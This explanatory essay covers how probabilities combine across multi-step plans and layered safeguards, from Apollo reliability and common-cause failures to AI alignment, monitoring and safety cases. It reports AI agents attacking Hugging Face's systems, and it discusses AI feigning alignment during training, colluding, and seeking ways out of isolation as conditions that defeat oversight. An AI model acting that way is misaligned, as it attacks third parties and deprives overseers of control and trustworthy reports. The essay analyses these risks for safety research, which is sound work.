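IPS News' *The Greatest Leap, part 5* reports that NASA's targets for Apollo were a 90% chance that a mission would land on the Moon and return, and 99.9% for crew safety. In December 1968 Jerome Lederer, NASA's head of safety for crewed flights, pointed out that Apollo 8 had 5.6 million parts, so about 5,600 would be defective even if 99.9% worked. If the flight had needed every part to work, its chance of success under Lusser's law would have had more than 2,400 zeros after the decimal point. Apollo 8 circled the Moon ten times that month and brought its crew home.

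Seven later missions set out to land, and six succeeded. According to GE, whose engineers worked on the programme, 12 astronauts walked on the Moon. Six out of seven is 86%, close to NASA's target, but seven flights are too few to distinguish a 90% chance of success from a 70% one. Even at 90% per mission, the chance of all seven succeeding was 48%.

The crews' survival is even harder to interpret. Nobody died on Apollo's 11 crewed flights, which is consistent with a 0.1% risk per flight, but even at a 10% risk there would have been a 31% chance of no deaths on any of the 11. This calculation excludes the three astronauts who died in 1967 when their spacecraft caught fire during a ground test.

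Multiplying the reliabilities of 5.6 million parts gives the wrong answer because a spacecraft can fly with thousands of faulty ones. Many parts were not essential, and others had spares. Engineers also kept testing and redesigning weak parts, so the reliabilities had changed by launch day.

People could change the plan during a flight too, as they did on Apollo 13. Two oxygen tanks supplied the fuel cells that powered the main spacecraft. One tank burst and damaged the other, so the crew lost both the original and the spare to a single failure. Flight controllers gave up the landing and moved the crew into the lunar module, which had its own oxygen, batteries and engine. The explosion had not reached the module, so it could serve as a lifeboat for most of the way home.

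### Spares that fail together

Redundancy means having more parts than a job needs, so that a machine can lose some and still work. Udwadia's *A Note on the Reliability of Redundant Systems* compares duplicating single components with duplicating whole subsystems, and finds that duplicating components generally works better. For the project with 20 independent components, each with a 95% chance of success, two completely separate designs gave a 59% chance that at least one would work. If engineers instead have two independent ways of making each component, and all the versions are compatible, the chance of success is (1 − 0.05²)^20, or 95%. In practice, parts from different designs often don't fit together, and the two ways of making a component may have the same flaw.

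A common-cause failure is the failure of several components at once for one shared reason. If two safeguards each fail 10% of the time, how often they fail together depends on how their failures are related. If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail together 1% of the time. If the same fault always disables both, they fail together 10% of the time. If each fails only when the other works, like a camera that doesn't work at night and a sensor that doesn't work in daylight, they never fail together.

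Shared causes hurt a set of safeguards but help a list of requirements.

| Two parts, each working 90% of the time | If they are independent | If they always fail together |
|---|---|---|
| The system needs both | 81% | 90% |
| Either one is enough | 99% | 90% |

So if things really tend to fail together, someone who assumes independence will be too pessimistic about requirements and too optimistic about safeguards.

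A simple model from nuclear engineering treats a fixed share of each safeguard's failures as coming from a cause that disables all of them. If each safeguard fails 10% of the time, the chance that every one fails is roughly:

| Number of safeguards | No shared failures | 1% of failures shared | 10% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |
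| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.1% | 1% |

In the last column, safeguards after the third add almost nothing. Finding and removing the shared cause would help much more.

Developing components separately does not guarantee that they will fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs do so in an experiment published in 1986. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification, without working together, and Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million test cases. Most versions gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 of the tests, and eight failed together on two tests. Joint failures were far more common than they would have been if the versions had failed independently. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and different programmers went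 wrong in the same places. These were student programs for a single problem, so the numbers don't carry over to other systems.

### Bets, broken cars and causes of death

When people can't count failures, they have to judge how likely failures are. Psychologists have found several errors in such judgements, some of which make the estimate too high and others too low.

In an experiment published in 1973, the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel had people choose between bets. One bet was on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red, a 50% chance. Another was on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time. That has a 48% chance, the same as seven successful Apollo landings in a row at NASA's target success rate. Most people preferred the seven draws, even though they were less likely to win. Most also preferred the 50% bet to a bet on drawing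 red at least once in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red, which has a 52% chance.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman explained this in 1974 as anchoring. People start from the 90% for a single draw and don't lower it enough for seven. Tversky and Kahneman thought the same habit makes people overestimate the chance that a plan with many steps will succeed and underestimate the chance that a complex system, such as a nuclear reactor, will fail. This supports conjunctive arguments, because it suggests that people's intuitions about long plans will be too hopeful. It doesn't undermine the arithmetic, since anyone who multiplies seven 90% chances together gets the right answer. The bets' chances of winning differed by only two percentage points, so the choices show the direction of the error but not its size.

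Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein studied a different error in 1978 using fault trees, which are diagrams with a branch for each way a system can fail. Their main example was a car that won't start. The full tree had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, other engine trouble and vandalism, and a last branch for "all other problems". People estimated how many failures out of 100 belonged to each branch, and put an average of 7.8 under "all other problems".

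Other people saw a tree that left out the starting system, ignition and vandalism. Based on the answers to the full tree, "all other problems" should have received 46.8, but it received 14. In a version without the battery, fuel system and engine trouble, it should have received 61.1 but received 22.7. Experienced mechanics also failed to notice how much was missing. Some people may have put a missing cause under a related remaining branch, which would be reasonable and might explain part of the gap.

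A forecaster who lists ten requirements is therefore likely to give too little weight to an eleventh that the list omits. This makes a conjunctive argument too optimistic, because the missing requirement can fail too. But a list can also omit ways of succeeding, which makes the argument too pessimistic.

In 1994 Tversky and Derek Koehler reported that people give a category a higher total probability when they judge its parts separately. Students estimated the chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a particular cause. On average, they gave natural causes 58%. When they judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, they gave 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%. They gave unnatural causes 32% as a single category, but their separate estimates for accidents, homicide and the rest added up to 53%. According to Tversky and Koehler, naming a case reminds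 people of evidence for it that a general description does not bring to mind.

This helps explain why a long list of ways a project could fail, or be rescued, makes that outcome look too likely. But Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that listing atypical examples of a category can lower its judged probability.

Joe Carlsmith accepts in his report on AI takeover, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), that extra premises tend to lower the final probability. He also says that stating an argument in only a few premises can hide how many things have to be true.

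| Error | Effect on the estimated chance of success |
|---|---|
| Judging a long plan as a whole, without multiplying | Too high |
| Leaving requirements off the list | Too high |
| Treating safeguards with a shared weakness as independent | Too high |
| Overrating each way to fail because it is on the list | Too low |
| Treating requirements that succeed together as independent | Too low |
| Leaving out spares, repairs and other designs | Too low |

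Multiplying probabilities carefully prevents only the first of these errors. Studies using marbles and car trouble can't show which error is the largest in a forecast about AI.

### Several safeguards on one AI

If any one of several safeguards can prevent a catastrophe, safety does not require all of them to work. Engineers call this defence in depth. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection meant to reduce the company's dependence on any single one. After its AI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI concluded that it should not rely only on sandboxes, the isolated environments in which it trains and tests AI. It relies mostly on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less sure how a model will behave. After release, when the model has more access to the world, its own alignment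 matters more.

How much protection the layers add depends on whether they would fail together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines this for alignment methods, beginning with ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated.

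Dung and Mai then check seven alignment methods against seven conditions that might defeat them:

- developers are unwilling to pay the cost of safety;
- AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps;
- AI learns early in training to pretend that it is aligned;
- AI systems collude with one another;
- training an AI in one bad habit makes it misbehave in many other ways;
- judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it;
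- good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

The easiest methods to add to present training are feedback from people, feedback from other AIs, and having a weaker system supervise a stronger one. Dung and Mai find that all three are vulnerable to the same five conditions in the list (the second, third, fifth, sixth and seventh). The methods with the fewest weaknesses are harder to adopt. One is to build an AI that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals. It would probably be less capable for some time, so companies that fear falling behind are unlikely to choose it.

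The results are more hopeful for debate and representation engineering as a pair. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find and change the patterns inside a network that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Every condition in the list except the last defeats at most one of these two methods. The last condition defeats six of the seven methods, so work on it could help nearly all of them.

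These results are a reason to doubt that the methods fail independently, but they don't measure how closely the failures are linked. A condition counts as a weakness if it gives a method a non-negligible chance of failing, which might mean 5% for one method and 90% for another, so two methods could share a weakness and still seldom fail together. Some entries are also debatable. In one method, a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AIs. This method is listed in the table as having no problems with deception or collusion, but Dung and Mai write in their discussion of it that it may be prone to both. They call their analysis exploratory and leave out monitoring and legal controls, whose weaknesses may be quite different.

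Developers also can't simply apply all seven methods to one system, because some work on a model that already has most of its abilities, while others assume that it acquires abilities and alignment together. It is also unknown whether debate works in practice and whether it can be added to the usual training process.

Growing capability is probably the most worrying shared cause of failure. It makes human feedback less reliable, because people can't judge work they don't understand, and it helps a system look for ways out of isolation. It also seems to weaken monitoring, since InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI found models harder to monitor as they become more capable. Three layers that fail independently in today's systems might therefore fail together in a later one. Developers can look for some signs of this in advance.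 OpenAI, for example, has its strongest models attack its isolated environments.

### Four ways to survive

The same reasoning applies to humanity's chances of surviving AI. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) treats four possible developments as layers of safety. Scientific barriers could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity could ban research that would make it so. If extremely powerful AI does appear, its goals could keep it from destroying humanity, or people could reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems. Any one of these would be enough to prevent catastrophe, so catastrophe requires all four to fail.

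If each of four layers has a 50% chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed, the chance of catastrophe is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. To get it below 1%, each of four equally reliable layers would need about a 68% chance of success. This is harder than it may seem, because each layer has to be that reliable in a world where the earlier ones have already failed. Cappelen and colleagues also consider a period of a few thousand years, and count a permanent loss of human autonomy as a failure to survive.

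They argue that the obstacles to the four stories are structurally independent. A ban, for instance, requires rival countries to cooperate, while scientific barriers do not. Grossi (2025) replies in *What are the odds?* that the layers depend on one another. The best way to oversee powerful AI may be to use other AI, which works only if that other AI is aligned. So if alignment fails, half the methods of oversight might fail too. This would raise oversight's chance of failure from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe to 9.4%. Counting a research ban as another possible method of oversight raises the chance of catastrophe to 10.4%.

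Grossi's numbers are inconsistent. He gives alignment a 50% chance and assumes that it would guarantee oversight by AI, so oversight by AI must have at least a 50% chance too, but his calculation gives it only 25%. His general point is still sound, because a layer that depends on another is useless once the other fails.

Trying one layer can also damage another. Grossi imagines a frightening accident that leads to a ban. In this scenario, research loses its funding, but somebody builds a powerful AI anyway. People would then know less about how to oversee it than if they had never tried the ban.

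He also considers survival stories that nobody has thought of. One such story with a 50% chance would halve the 6.25%, and four would reduce it to 0.4%. Nobody can know how many to include. These stories belong to the "all other problems" branch, and people are poor at judging what that branch should contain.

### Confidence in a safety case

Some industries require developers to argue in writing that their systems are safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. This standard is looser than Yampolskiy's, since "safe enough" in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) means only that a system poses no unacceptable risk.

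The main claim in a safety case rests on smaller claims, and those rest on evidence. If the main claim needs all the smaller ones, the doubts about them can add up, so five claims held with 95% confidence each could leave 25% doubt about the main claim. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who study safety cases, describe this sum as a cautious estimate, but it covers only the claims that somebody wrote down.

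A case can also contain two lines of argument, either of which would be enough. Bev Littlewood and David Wright modelled this in 2007 for a software-based safety system, with one line based on testing and the other on formal verification. In one plausible example, adding the second line cut the remaining doubt to a third of what it had been. In others, completely favourable evidence from the second line reduced confidence in the whole case. This can happen because a perfect test record can make people wonder whether the test would have detected a failure.

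Several researchers have proposed ways to combine confidence in the separate claims of a safety case into one figure for the whole case. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed these methods in 2017 and showed that the methods can give implausible results. They found little evidence that engineers could trust any of them. So a safety case that concludes a system is "99% safe" deserves some suspicion, even if every claim in it is reasonable.

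OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

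The proposal covers alignment training, containment and monitoring, but according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, it applies only to reinforcement learning and not to the use of the finished model. Under the review process that the journalist Bu Shuqing describes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone other than the case's author would look for flaws in the case and write a dissent report, which the training team would have to answer. Senior leaders would then review the case, and any of them could veto the run. If a new problem might invalidate the case, OpenAI would pause every run that depends on it.

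The protection the three areas give together depends on what they share. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each area needs five things to go right, each with a 95% chance, and that success in one area is enough. If everything is independent, all three areas fail 1.2% of the time. If one of the five things is common to all three areas, such as a trustworthy record of what the AI did, they all fail 5.6% of the time, nearly five times as often.

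The reviewers are safeguards too. If three leaders each have a 50% chance of spotting a fatal flaw, and they judge independently, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one will spot it. If all three read the same document and trust the same test results, that chance could be as low as 50%. A dissent report could help if its writer can see evidence that the training team did not select.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi doubted that the proposal would be enough but thought it would be far better than existing practice if fully implemented. By November OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and had held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety standards. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's leaders later proposed requiring every company to show adequate safeguards before its models pass a set level of capability. They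 left open who would enforce this. If greater capability weakens several safeguards at once, evidence from below that level may be a poor guide to how they will work together above it.
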